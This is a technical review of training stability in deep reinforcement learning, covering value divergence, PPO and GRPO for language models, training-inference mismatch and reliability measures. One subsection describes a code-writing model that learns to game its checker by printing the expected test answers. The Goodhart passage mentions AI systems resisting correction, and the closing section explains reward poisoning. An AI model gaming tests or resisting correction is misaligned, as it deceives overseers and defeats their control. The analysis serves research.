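Experience from a robot or a slow simulator is slow to collect, so some agents make many updates for each new transition, but these agents often stop learning. A common explanation was that they overfit their early experience, and the usual remedy was to reset the network's weights periodically. *Dissecting Deep RL with High Update Ratios* (Hussing, Voelcker and colleagues, 2024) found that diverging value estimates were a large part of the problem.

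Hussing and colleagues tested soft actor-critic (SAC), which learns continuous actions off-policy. SAC already has two critics, each with a slowly updated target copy, and its targets use the lower of the two copies' estimates to counter overestimation. They collected 1,000 random transitions on a task in which a simulated finger spins an object, then made 25,000, 50,000 or 100,000 updates on those transitions before resuming normal training. The estimates became far too large even for the states and actions in the data, where overfitting would have made them accurate. More updates led to larger values and slower learning afterwards, although many runs eventually recovered.

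The divergence probably starts when the critic overestimates an action missing from the data, since no stored transition corrects the error. SAC's target uses the action the current policy would take in the next state. If the policy picks the overestimated action, bootstrapping carries the error into the estimates for actions that are in the data. When Hussing and colleagues kept the policy close to the stored actions, the divergence became much smaller but didn't disappear. They suspect that the Adam optimiser amplifies it, because its momentum keeps pushing the weights in the same direction.

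Weight decay and dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, didn't reduce the divergence enough. Hussing and colleagues then divided the critic's last feature vector by its length, which they call output feature normalisation. This gives every feature vector a length of 1, so the last layer alone has to learn the scale of the values. If an update changes only that layer, it can't move any other estimate further than it moves the one it corrects. In the example with w and 2w, by contrast, each correction at the first state moved the second state's estimate twice as far.

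With this change, the values no longer diverged in the finger task, and the agent started learning as soon as normal training resumed. On 15 standard control tasks with ten seeds each, the agent clearly outperformed SAC without resets at both 8 and 32 updates per transition. With 8 updates, it performed about as well as SAC with resets at 32. The change also made learning possible on difficult simulated dog tasks, where the agent performed comparably to TD-MPC2, which plans with a learned model.

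Normalising the features limits how far an error about an unseen action can spread, and new experience can then correct the error. Normalisation doesn't supply the missing data, so an agent that learns only from a fixed data set would never get that correction. A stable start also doesn't guarantee that the values will stay reasonable. On a humanoid running task with 32 updates per transition, SAC's values diverged at arbitrary points in training.

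### Larger networks and constrained inputs

Normalisation has also made larger value networks practical. Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2026) recount in *Temporal Difference Learning with Constrained Initial Representations* that simply enlarging the networks could reduce performance. In 2024, an agent called BRO overcame this problem with strong regularisation. SimBa, a network design that includes normalisation, then outperformed BRO.

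Lyu and colleagues' method, CIR, normalises the outputs of the network's first layer and passes them through a tanh function, which keeps each one between −1 and 1. This limits how much an unfamiliar input can change the signals in later layers. CIR also adds connections that skip layers and combines value estimates in a different way. It matched or beat strong recent methods on many continuous control tasks, including some with humanoid robots.

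The theorems behind CIR cover only linear approximators. Applying tanh to fixed features gives another set of fixed features, so convergence for on-policy TD already follows from the theorem of Tsitsiklis and Van Roy if the new features are linearly independent. The stronger result, convergence to a unique global minimum, is for gradient descent on the squared TD error with a ridge penalty. Random transitions can bias the minimum of that objective, and the deep agent uses a different objective.

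## Policy gradient methods, from control tasks to language models

Policy gradient methods adjust the policy directly by following the gradient of the expected return. Because this objective is fixed, convergence is easier to prove than for semi-gradient updates. Small steps also change the action probabilities only slightly, which avoids a greedy policy's abrupt switches between actions.

### The policy gradient theorem

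One might expect this gradient to be hard to estimate, because a new policy also visits different states. In 1999, Sutton, McAllester and colleagues proved in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* that the learner doesn't need to know how those visits change. The gradient of the expected return is

∇E[G] = Σ d(s) Σ Q^π(s, a)∇π(a|s; w), summed over states s and actions a

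where d(s) is the discounted number of times the policy visits s. The formula contains no derivative of d. Since ∇π = π∇log π, an agent can estimate the sum by following its own policy. The REINFORCE algorithm moves w along G∇log π(a|s; w) after each action, where G is the return from that step on.

According to *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019), it is "folklore" that policy gradient methods converge to a stationary point if the objective is smooth and the gradient estimates are unbiased, with limits on their variance. The approximator doesn't have to be linear. *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods to (Almost) Locally Optimal Policies* (2019) assumes bounded rewards, a differentiable policy and regularity conditions on ∇log π. Common softmax and Gaussian policies can satisfy the conditions on ∇log π, as can a smooth neural network, at least while its weights stay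 in a bounded region.

Full returns are noisy, so most methods replace G with a critic's estimate. Sutton and colleagues give two conditions under which this substitution leaves the policy gradient unchanged. The critic's gradient with respect to its own parameters must equal ∇log π, which they call compatibility. Its parameters must also be at a stationary point of the squared value error, weighted by how often the current policy visits each state-action pair.

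Such a critic can give the exact gradient even when its value estimates are far off. Suppose a state has two equally likely actions, worth 10 and 8, and the policy has one parameter, the preference for the first action. Then ∇log π is 0.5 for the first action and −0.5 for the second. A compatible critic's estimates must have the form 0.5θ and −0.5θ, and the best fit is 1 and −1. Both estimates are off by 9, but they give a gradient of 0.25 × (1 + 1) = 0.5, the same as the true gradient, 0.25 × (10 − 8).

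The convergence theorem of Sutton and colleagues also assumes bounded rewards, bounded second derivatives of π, and step sizes that shrink to zero but have an infinite sum. The gradient of the expected return then goes to zero. Sutton and colleagues describe the result as a locally optimal policy, though a zero gradient also allows saddle points. The theorem assumes exact averages instead of samples, and a critic that is completely refitted after every policy update. A footnote adds that a compatible critic may have to be linear in the features ∇log π, which would put an ordinary neural critic outside the theorem.

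In the worst-case problem of Young and Sutton, an incompatible critic leads an actor-critic method to the worse path. Going right is better by 2, so if the policy goes right with probability p, the gradient with respect to its preference for right is 2p(1 − p), and REINFORCE moves towards the better path on average. The critic estimates that left is better by 1, so the actor-critic gradient is −p(1 − p), which lowers the preference for right.

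### When the stationary point is the best policy

For a softmax policy with a separate preference for each state and action, the derivative of the expected return with respect to one preference is

d(s)π(a|s)[Q^π(s, a) − V^π(s)]

If the agent can start in any state, d(s) is positive everywhere. If every derivative is then zero at finite preferences, no action in any state is better than the policy's average, so the policy is optimal. But the preferences usually grow without bound, so a proof also has to cover the limit. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* provides global guarantees comparable to those for value iteration.

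Convergence can still be very slow. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 and the other gives 0, and a single parameter sets the preference for the better action. With exact gradients and a step size of 0.1, raising the better action's probability to 0.5 takes about 130 updates if it starts at 0.1 and about 10,000 if it starts at 0.001.

Policy gradient methods usually lose their guarantee of global convergence when they use function approximation. *The Definitive Guide to Policy Gradients in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that the proofs it covers establish only local convergence in this setting. However, *Ordering-based Conditions for Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods* (2025) proves that softmax policy gradient can find the best policy even when its linear features cannot represent the values exactly. The proof's conditions concern the ordering of the actions instead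 of the size of the approximation error, which fits the earlier point that a policy needs to rank actions correctly more than it needs accurate values.

### Proximal policy optimisation

PPO collects a batch of data with a policy π_old and then takes several gradient steps on it. For each action, let κ = π(a|s; w)/π_old(a|s), and let A be the advantage, an estimate of how much better the action is than the policy's average. PPO maximises

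E[min(κA, clip(κ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A)]

where clip moves κ to the nearest end of the range if it lies outside. Suppose ε = 0.2 and the old policy took an action with probability 0.50:

| New probability | κ | A | κA | Clipped term | Objective | Effect of the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 1.3 | +2 | 2.6 | 2.4 | 2.4 | None |
| 0.65 | 1.3 | −2 | −2.6 | −2.4 | −2.6 | Lowers the probability |
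| 0.35 | 0.7 | +2 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.4 | Raises the probability |
| 0.35 | 0.7 | −2 | −1.4 | −1.6 | −1.6 | None |

The gradient becomes zero only when the probability has already moved more than 20% in the direction that the advantage favours. A clipped sample doesn't pull the probability back, so updates from other samples can move it further, as happened with the churn that Tang and Berseth measured.

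PPO departs from the theorem in several ways. As Elelimy and colleagues point out, it trains its critic with semi-gradient TD updates, which biases the advantages (Gradient PPO changes these updates). After the first step on a batch, κ corrects for the new action probabilities but not for the different states that the new policy would visit. Clipping removes some of the gradient. Practitioners also often keep the step size fixed, so sampling noise never averages out.

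Boyi Liu and colleagues proved in 2019 that a version called neural PPO converges to a globally optimal policy when its networks are wide enough. Their proof relies on very wide networks being nearly linear, and their version penalises distance from the old policy instead of clipping κ. *The Definitive Guide to Policy Gradients in Deep Reinforcement Learning* also reports a proof that PPO converges to a locally optimal policy when the actor and critic learn on two different timescales. Gallici and colleagues' remark that PPO lacks a convergence proof with neural networks is therefore fair for PPO as people usually run it, but not for every variant.

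### Training language models without a critic

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. When it is trained with reinforcement learning, the state is the text so far and the action is the next token. For a mathematics problem, a program can check the final answer and give a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) drops the learned critic. It samples a group of responses to the same prompt and calculates each response's advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward from its reward, then dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If correct responses earn 1, wrong ones earn 0, and one response in eight is correct, the mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so the correct response gets an advantage of 2.65 and each wrong one gets −0.38. GRPO applies this advantage to every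 token in the response, uses PPO's clipping, and usually penalises distance from the original model.

GRPO has no critic and does not bootstrap, so the deadly triad does not apply as such. But it also loses part of REINFORCE's guarantee. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, note that even its on-policy update need not be the gradient of any fixed objective. One reason is that the standard version divides each response's contribution by its length, so a correct answer of 100 tokens has ten times the weight of a correct answer of 1,000 tokens.

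### Collapse from stale data

Some responses take much longer to generate than others. To keep the hardware busy, many systems generate text with an older copy of the model while training continues. Song and colleagues trained Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on 7,500 mathematics problems, using GRPO without any correction for old data. They varied the learning rate and the number of updates between refreshes of the copy. The table gives the update at which the reward collapsed, which was the same for both models:

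| Updates between refreshes | Learning rate 10⁻⁶ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 32 | 64 | No collapse | No collapse |
| 16 | 32 | 64 | 160 | No collapse |
| 32 | 32 | 64 | 160 | 320 |

Runs were stable when the product of the refresh interval and the learning rate was at most 1.6 × 10⁻⁶, and collapsed when it was 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ or more. The learning rate alone determined how soon they collapsed. A lower rate can therefore delay a collapse without preventing it, and a long period of rising reward doesn't show that a run is stable.

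At a refresh interval of 32, the 3-billion-parameter model remained stable for about 1,400 updates with learning rates of 8 × 10⁻⁸ or less. The pattern in the collapse times is less precise than it looks, because collapses could be recorded only at multiples of the refresh interval. Most settings were also run only once. Song and colleagues prove that the bias from old data is at most proportional to the learning rate times the lag, but they have to assume the positive feedback that turns this bias into a collapse.

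### Two programs that disagree about the same model

Training can collapse even when the inference engine, which generates text quickly, has the same weights as the trainer, which computes the gradients. The two programs may use different number formats or add numbers in a different order, and the order matters because each sum is rounded. In one 4-bit format, (0.5 + 0.5) + 2 is 3, but 0.5 + (0.5 + 2) is 2. The programs therefore assign slightly different probabilities to the same token, which makes the data off-policy.

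*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) isolates this effect with VeXact, an inference engine whose probabilities match the trainer's bit for bit. The experiment used REINFORCE to train Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which passes each token through only part of the network. With vLLM, a standard inference engine, the training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255 after step 280, and the score on a mathematics competition fell from 0.293 to 0.067. With VeXact, the reward rose to 0.753 and the competition score to 0.534.

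GRPO's clipping did not solve the problem. A smaller model kept a training reward of about 0.93 with VeXact. With vLLM, the reward dropped to about 0.4 when the clipped ratio used the inference engine's probabilities, and eventually to almost zero when it used the trainer's. In that last run, common measures of the distance between the old and new policies stayed nearly flat for the first 700 steps, although the reward was already falling.

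Marek and Ryabinin (2026), in *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning*, explain how such small differences can accumulate. Suppose every response earns a reward of 1, so there is nothing to learn. At some point in the text there are two possible tokens, and the trainer gives the first a probability of 0.60, while the inference engine gives it 0.58. With respect to the trainer's preference for the first token, ∇log π is 0.4 for the first token and −0.6 for the second. The average update is proportional to

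0.58 × 0.4 − 0.42 × 0.6 = −0.02

when it should be zero. This moves the trainer towards the inference engine. If the engine stayed at 0.58, the movement would stop there. But the engine then receives the trainer's new weights, and if rounding lowers the probability again, the trainer keeps chasing it downwards. Marek and Ryabinin call this part of the update drift. Subtracting the group's mean reward reduces drift without eliminating it, because partial responses that are likely to succeed still have a positive expected advantage, and those that already contain a mistake have a negative one.

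Their remedy, score centering, subtracts the average of ∇log π under the inference engine's probabilities, which is −0.02 in the example. They tested it on Qwen3-30B-A3B with increasingly coarse number formats in the inference engine. With 8-bit numbers, even the uncorrected method reached 58% training accuracy. In the coarsest setting, score centering reached 30%, truncated importance weighting reached 12%, and every other method ended below 5%. They deliberately made the mismatch severe as a substitute for long runs with a milder one, so these results don't show how much a well-engineered system would gain.

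### Why importance weights are not enough

Importance weights could in principle correct both stale data and numerical mismatch. The exact correction takes the ratio of each token's probability under the trainer to its probability under the inference engine, and multiplies these ratios across the whole response. If each of 1,000 tokens is 1% more likely under the trainer, the product is about 21,000. Most methods therefore weight each token separately. This is an approximation, and even a single ratio can be extreme. A token with probability 0.001 in the inference engine and 0.02 in the trainer gets a weight of 20. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that truncating such weights reduces variance but adds bias, and that mismatch is especially severe in mixture-of-experts models.

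Group sequence policy optimisation (GSPO) uses one ratio per response, the geometric mean of the token ratios, which is 1.01 in the example with 1,000 tokens. Using the mean limits the variance, but the mean is not the exact importance weight.

In *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Zhou and Lan (2026) compared corrections for the two sources of mismatch. They trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model on an arithmetic game for 40 steps, three times per setting. The inference engine either used 8-bit numbers or kept the initial weights throughout. Test accuracy started at 8.2% and reached 46.5% with on-policy training.

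| Correction | Accuracy with 8-bit engine | Accuracy with old weights |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.4% | 0.2% |
| PPO clipping | 26.2% | 0.0% |
| Truncated importance weights | 43.2% | 20.9% |
| Score centering | 46.5% | 12.2% |
| Both weights and centering | 46.0% | 32.0% |

Li and colleagues argue that the numerical difference stays roughly constant, so subtracting it works well. The lag comes from the trainer's own updates, and any remaining bias enters the next update and increases the lag. Their method clips the ratio relative to the old model weights and refreshes the inference engine when a few large importance weights dominate the average. With old model weights, it reached 31.7% accuracy, about the same as importance weighting and centering together, and no correction came close to on-policy accuracy.

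PPO's failure with old weights conflicts with Marek and Ryabinin's results, in which PPO still worked with them. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the policy in the denominator of κ. Their version of PPO used the trainer's policy from just before each batch, so the clip did not limit how far the trainer had moved from the old weights.

Researchers also disagree about whether the numerical mismatch between the two programs is constant. *Beyond Precision* (2026) argues that it changes during training and proposes repeatedly halving the learning rate until the rate reaches a minimum. Forty steps are too few to rule out slow growth. Both accounts support smaller updates when the two programs start to diverge.

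Another remedy is to discard unreliable responses. *LongCat-Next* (2026), which describes a multimodal language model, reports that severe mismatch on a few tokens, or even one, frequently triggered collapse. Truncating importance weights delayed collapse by only a few steps, while strict filtering kept the bad data out. In the VeXact experiments, combining truncation with the rejection of whole responses nearly matched the run without mismatch. However, filtering can also discard useful data.

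Developers now often combine these remedies. *s³* (2026), a report on training groups of cooperating language models, describes a method that uses only data at most four updates old, masks tokens with extreme ratios, and applies score centering to remove the drift that masking causes.

### When the model stops exploring

A policy can also lose so much entropy that it produces nearly the same response every time. If all the responses in a group earn the same reward, GRPO's advantages are zero and the reward term has no gradient. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, a group of eight responses contains a correct answer less than 1% of the time, so learning on that problem almost stops even though the policy is far from optimal.

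Clipping may contribute to this. With ε = 0.2, a token with probability 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before its gradient vanishes, while a token with probability 0.90 can rise to 1. DAPO, a 2025 variant of GRPO, lets a token's probability rise by a larger percentage than it can fall, which gives unlikely tokens more room to grow. With an upper limit of 1.28, for example, the token at 0.01 can reach 0.0128. DAPO also replaces prompts for which every response earns the same reward. These changes don't address numerical mismatch, and DAPO collapsed in Marek and Ryabinin's tests with a coarse number format.

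More entropy isn't always better. In the LongCat-Next runs, entropy rose sharply along with the mismatch and the size of the gradients.

### Converging on the wrong reward

The theorem of Sutton and colleagues requires the rewards to be bounded, but they don't have to measure what the designer wants, so training can converge to a policy that does the wrong thing. Suppose a model writes programs, and a checker accepts 95% of the correct ones because the others run out of time. The checker also accepts every program that merely recognises the test cases and prints the expected answers. If the model writes such a program with probability p and a correct one otherwise, the gradient with respect to its preference for cheating is 0.05p(1 − p). This is always positive, so exact gradient ascent always makes cheating more likely. Because the reward rises throughout, rather than falling as it does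 in a collapse, the designer has to inspect the programs or test them on new cases to find the problem.

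## How instability in training shows up in the learned policy

Unstable value estimates affect an agent's return only if they change its actions in states where the choice matters. When they do, runs with different random seeds may end in different policies, performance may drop between checkpoints of one run, the agent may lose a skill it had learned, or a policy with a good average return may fail in rare states.

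### Different seeds, different results

The random seed determines a network's initial weights and the random choices during training, such as exploratory actions. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017), Henderson, Islam and colleagues trained TRPO ten times on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, and changed only the seed. When they split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group, the two learning curves looked as if they came from different algorithms, and the difference was statistically significant in a t-test (t = −9.09, p = 0.0016). Since all ten runs used the same algorithm and settings, this was a false positive. The paper shows only one of the 126 ways to split ten runs into two groups of five, so the experiment shows that averages of five runs can mislead this badly, but not how often they do. According to *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), every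 deep reinforcement learning paper that Henderson and colleagues reviewed, including their own, used five seeds or fewer.

The spread depends heavily on the task. With five runs on each, the 95% confidence interval for PPO's mean return was 1,920 to 4,165 on HalfCheetah and 2,589 to 2,847 on Hopper, a one-legged robot. Returns also depend on the code. Three implementations of TRPO with the same network size averaged 1,939, 834 and 205 on HalfCheetah.

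Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, measured how many runs are needed to compare algorithms reliably. They trained five algorithms 100 times on each of 26 Atari games, with 100,000 steps per run. They then drew small sets of runs at random to simulate studies that train each algorithm only a few times. Reliable comparisons of the median score across games, the field's usual summary, needed about 50 to 100 runs, and 20 or 30 were not enough. Even with 100 runs, the medians from different sets of runs of the same algorithm could differ by 20%.

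They recommend reporting the interquartile mean, which averages the middle half of all runs, with a bootstrap interval. The researcher computes this interval by repeatedly resampling the runs with replacement and recalculating the mean. The interval measures uncertainty about an algorithm's typical score, not the spread between runs. Quadrupling the number of runs roughly halves the interval's width but doesn't reduce the spread faced by someone who trains a single policy.

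Two seeds can also reach the same return with different policies. A direct comparison could use the measure that Schaul and colleagues applied to successive updates:

½ Σ |π(a|s) − π′(a|s)|, summed over the actions a

This is 0 if both policies have the same action probabilities in state s, and 1 if they never take the same action there.

### Equal means, unequal risks

Chan, Fishman and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, separate dispersion from risk. For dispersion they use the interquartile range, the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles. For risk they use conditional value at risk, the average of all results at or below a chosen percentile. An invented example with 20 runs per algorithm shows why both are necessary:

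| | Algorithm A | Algorithm B |
|---|---|---|
| Returns | 2 runs at 90, 16 at 100, 2 at 110 | 2 runs at 10, 18 at 110 |
| Mean | 100 | 100 |
| Interquartile range | 0 | 0 |
| Interquartile mean | 100 | 110 |
| Mean of the worst tenth | 90 | 10 |

The interquartile range is the same for both because B's failures lie outside the middle half of its runs, and the interquartile mean is better for B. The problem appears only in the worst tenth of runs, and a small experiment would probably miss it. If one run in ten fails, a set of five runs contains no failure 59% of the time. A 95% chance of seeing at least one failure requires 29 runs.

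Chan and colleagues apply the two kinds of measure to three sources of variation:

| Source of variation | Dispersion | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints within a run | Interquartile range of the changes between checkpoints | Mean of the largest drops, from the previous checkpoint or from an earlier peak |
| Training runs | Interquartile range across runs | Mean of the worst runs |
| Episodes with a finished policy | Interquartile range across episodes | Mean of the worst episodes |

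One study trained five algorithms on a set of MuJoCo tasks, with 30 runs of two million steps per task, and tested each final policy for 30 episodes. The best median returns came from SAC and from TD3, which is an off-policy actor-critic method descended from DDPG. SAC beat TD3 on every measure of reliability during training, but the final policies of both did relatively poorly on every measure of reliability across episodes. A developer who chose an algorithm by its median return would therefore have chosen one whose final policies were among the less consistent from episode to episode.

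These results are rankings, so they don't show how much the algorithms differed. Chan and colleagues tuned each algorithm for its final performance, and tuning for consistency might have changed the order. *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026) uses their two measures of dispersion during training to study how the choice of reward function affects the reliability of cyber-defence agents.

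### Drops between checkpoints

If a run scores 50, 80, 70, 60 and 90 at successive checkpoints, its largest drop from one checkpoint to the next is 10, but its largest drop from an earlier peak, called the drawdown, is 20. Averaging over seeds can hide both drops. For example, if each of ten runs scores 0 at a different one of ten checkpoints and 100 at the others, the average curve is flat at 90.

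*For SALE* (2023) looks for drops in the performance of TD3 when trained for 5 million steps. For each evaluation in the last million steps, it checks whether performance falls by a given percentage within the next few evaluations. Large drops were common even this late in training.

Some papers report the highest score a run reached, which hides these drops. Agarwal and colleagues found that this practice had made the published results for one Atari agent, CURL, look better than those for another, DER. When they evaluated DER the same way, it scored far higher than CURL.

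One possible cause is that the updates don't raise the return. *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients* (2018) compares the true reward with the objective the algorithm maximises. For PPO, steps along the update direction consistently lowered the true reward, even with many samples. TRPO's update direction matched the true reward much more closely.

### One update away from failure

Rahn, D'Oro and colleagues (2023), in *Policy Optimization in a Noisy Neighborhood*, asked how much a single update can change the return. They took 600 policies from runs of TD3, SAC and PPO (20 seeds per algorithm and 10 checkpoints per seed). They made 1,000 copies of each policy, updated each copy once with a different batch of data, and tested it for 1,000 time steps. The simulated robots always started in the same state, and the physics and the tested policies were deterministic, so all differences in return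 came from the weights.

Policies with similar average returns reacted very differently to updates. Some had about the same return after almost every update, while for others up to roughly 10% of updates gave less than half the most common return. One Hopper policy had a fast but unstable gait, but another with a similar return moved upright and tolerated updates well.

Rahn and colleagues compared successful and failing versions of the same TD3 policy to find out how the bad updates caused failures. The two versions usually earned almost identical rewards until the failing one made a sudden misstep. The walking robot then fell, which ended the episode, while HalfCheetah got stuck in a position where it earned little. A small change in the weights may therefore leave most of a policy's behaviour intact but cause one error that ruins the episode, rather than make the policy slightly worse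 everywhere.

Rahn and colleagues also tested mixtures of two policies, made by averaging their weights in different proportions. Mixtures of policies from the same TD3 run typically performed well too, but many mixtures of policies from different runs had very low returns. Along the paths within a run, they found policies with similar returns that were much less sensitive to updates. They therefore advise against simply deploying the last policy of a run.

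Jabs, Mohan and Lindauer (*Moments Matter*, 2026) used the same measure on PPO, with ten seeds and 60 million steps per task. They tried to make the policies less sensitive by replacing PPO's critic with one that predicts the whole distribution of returns. Their method lowers an action's advantage if that distribution has heavy tails, as measured by its kurtosis. The table gives the standard deviation of the return after a single update. It includes a method, based on work by Rahn and colleagues, that rejects updates that risk a low return. The second column shows how closely the PPO critic's estimates followed the actual returns after updates.

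| Task | Correlation of critic and return | PPO | Rejecting risky updates | Kurtosis penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.49 | 106 | 89 | 77 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.74 | 265 | 370 | 413 |
| Hopper | 0.50 | 234 | 207 | 58 |
| Walker2D | 0.20 | 799 | 643 | 196 |

The penalty reduced the spread by about 75% on Hopper and Walker2D, at similar average returns, but increased it by 56% on HalfCheetah. Jabs and colleagues conclude that PPO is unstable where its critic follows the returns poorly, but four tasks are too few to establish this. PPO's spread was also larger on HalfCheetah, where the critic did best, than on Ant or Hopper, though the tasks have different reward scales.

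*Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* (2026) measures how far random changes, rather than training updates, can move a policy's weights before half of 64 altered copies lose the task. With evolution strategies, which improve a policy by testing many randomly altered copies of it, this distance was 2.2 to 5.7 times as large as with PPO, depending on the threshold for losing the task. The measure counts only policies that already solved the task. This excluded 27% of PPO's checkpoints from the last five tasks, so the comparison may make PPO look better than it was.

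### Forgetting a catastrophe

An agent that avoids a mistake stops collecting data about it. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli et al., 2018) showed that a DQN agent can then forget why it avoided the mistake and repeat it. Suppose the replay buffer holds a million transitions, 100 of which show a crash. A batch of 32 then includes a crash about once in 300 updates. After another million safe steps, the buffer contains no crashes. Updates for other states then gradually change the network's low value estimates for the states before a crash. Eventually the agent may crash again and relearn to avoid those states.

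Lipton and colleagues counted catastrophes on two small problems: Adventure Seeker, which has one continuous state variable and two actions, and Cart-Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. On Cart-Pole, DQN typically had 4,000 to 5,000 catastrophes. An on-policy variant based on SARSA didn't solve the problem, so off-policy learning can't be the only cause.

Their remedy is a second network, the fear model, which predicts the probability F(s) that a catastrophe will follow within a fixed number of steps. Half of its training examples always come from states that preceded a catastrophe, even when such states have become rare. The agent then subtracts λF(s′) from the Q-learning target. On Adventure Seeker, agents with a fear model stopped having catastrophes within 14 runs. On Cart-Pole, some had only a few hundred catastrophes over millions of steps. In the Atari game Seaquest,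 however, the catastrophe rate stayed about the same while the reward rose.

If the best policy enters dangerous states at most a fraction ε of the time, and the fear model is accurate, the penalty lowers average reward per step by at most λε. For λ = 40, the value in Adventure Seeker, and ε = 1%, this bound is 0.4, which is large when rewards lie between 0 and 1. The method also requires the designer to recognise a catastrophe when it happens. Lipton and colleagues add that it might fail where a single action can cause a disaster from any state, since there would be no warning signs to learn.

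### Failures in rare states

A policy that has stopped changing can still fail in unusual situations. Suppose one policy earns 100 in 999 out of 1,000 episodes and −1,000 in the remaining one, while a more cautious policy always earns 98. The first has the higher mean, 98.9, so an algorithm that maximises expected return will choose it. A test of 30 episodes has only a 3% chance of revealing the failure, and a 95% chance requires about 3,000 episodes. The mean return over the worst tenth of episodes is still 89, so the tester has to look at the worst thousandth to measure this risk.

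*Example When Local Optimal Policies Contain Unstable Control* (2022) makes a similar point about policies trained with PPO for a range of physical conditions. A locally optimal policy may lose control under some conditions if this raises its expected return over the whole range. Physics determines which policies are stable under a given condition, but the expected return also depends on how often each condition comes up in training. A proof of convergence to a local optimum therefore doesn't guarantee that the policy is stable under every condition.

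### Whether convergence makes policies repeatable

Some convergence theorems imply that training is repeatable. Tabular Q-learning approaches the same values from every starting point, so all seeds eventually give the same greedy policy, except where two actions are equally good. Most theorems for neural networks guarantee only convergence to a stationary point, and there may be many. For example, gradient descent with small steps on (w² − 1)² takes a positive w to 1 and a negative w to −1. If the agent goes right when w is positive and left when it is negative, every run converges, but seeds that start w with opposite signs produce opposite policies. Runs on Young and Sutton's two-fixed-points problem can also converge to different policies.

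Different runs can learn the same policy even if their value estimates never converge. For example, if the estimate for one action swings between 10 and 12 forever and the estimate for the other swings between 5 and 7, the greedy policy never changes. Runs that learn the same policy may also all learn a bad one, as in the worst case that Young and Sutton constructed.

The experimental evidence is mixed. In the Atari study by van Hasselt and colleagues, runs with unrealistic values usually scored worse, so preventing divergence should eliminate some of the bad runs. But returns also swing sharply without bootstrapping. In behaviour cloning, a network learns to copy recorded actions, so its targets are fixed. *Butterfly Effects of SGD Noise* (2023) reports that good and bad policies were still very close together in this setting. The training loss varied by less than 1% of its range, while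 the reward of neighbouring policies varied widely. Small errors in the actions can add up over an episode, and the loss on recorded data doesn't measure this accumulation.

None of these studies of variability compares a convergent method with its semi-gradient counterpart. Chan and colleagues included REINFORCE, which follows an unbiased estimate of the gradient and had the lowest median return on the MuJoCo tasks, but it differs from the other algorithms in too many ways for the comparison to isolate the effect of convergence. QRC(λ) and Q(λ) would make a better pair because they differ mainly in the gradient correction. A test should compare their worst runs, their drawdowns and how often policies trained with different seeds choose the same action.

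### The objective satisfaction assumption

A learner that converges to the best solution for its training data may still behave badly on other data. In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) use "objective satisfaction assumption" to mean the belief that a trained model optimises its specified objective. Their formal version requires the model to be the best of all possible functions under the conditions in which it will be used.

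Let L be the error under those conditions and f̂ the trained model. Let f_data be the network that best fits the training data, f_net the best network of that design for real use, and f\* the best function of any kind. The excess error of the trained model is then

L(f̂) − L(f\*) = [L(f̂) − L(f_data)] + [L(f_data) − L(f_net)] + [L(f_net) − L(f\*)]

The three brackets are the optimisation error, the estimation error and the approximation error. A convergence proof concerns only the optimisation error, and rules that error out only if the proof guarantees a global optimum on the training data.

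The optimisation error can be negative, although Maier and colleagues state that none of these errors can be. Suppose the true value of a state is 10, the returns in the training data average 13, and training stops early with an estimate of 11. If L is the squared distance from the true value, the optimisation error is 1 − 9 = −8, the estimation error is 9 and the approximation error is 0. Training to convergence would raise the total error from 1 to 9.

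The estimation error also covers situations missing from the data. Maier and colleagues give the example of an image classifier that learned to recognise insects partly by the leaves behind them, and so may fail on other backgrounds. Further training on the same pictures would not correct this. An agent that has only seen an obstacle in one place could likewise learn to avoid the place instead of the obstacle.

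Maier and colleagues conclude that the assumption is almost surely false in practice. This is plausible, but the assumption is so strict that a policy 0.01% below the optimal return would violate it. Its failure therefore doesn't show that the gap is large or dangerous. They also argue that, because objectives are imperfect too, strong optimisation could push general-purpose AI systems towards behaviour their developers never intended, and they call for a limit on such optimisation. That conclusion needs further premises about which errors optimisation amplifies and how capable systems tend to resist correction. They support these premises with earlier theoretical and empirical work, but do not test them in new experiments.

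## Whether an unstable learner is easier to manipulate

Reward poisoning means altering the rewards a learner sees during training in order to change the policy it learns. For example, a recommender system that learns from clicks gets its rewards from its users, some of whom may click to promote a product. Instability can make a learner easier to manipulate in some cases, because training that magnifies small errors can also magnify deliberate ones, and a greedy policy can reverse after a tiny change in the estimates. But a learner that converges can also be easy to manipulate, sometimes because it converges.

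### How false rewards accumulate

Suppose each update multiplies the existing error in an estimate by 0.9, and a false reward then adds ε. If this happens at every update, the error approaches

ε(1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 10ε

If a disturbance of size ε happens only once, 100 further updates shrink its effect to about 0.00003ε. With the factor of 1.08 from the diverging two-state example, the effect grows about 2,200-fold over the same number of updates. If w starts at exactly 0, one false reward determines whether the estimates go to plus or minus infinity.

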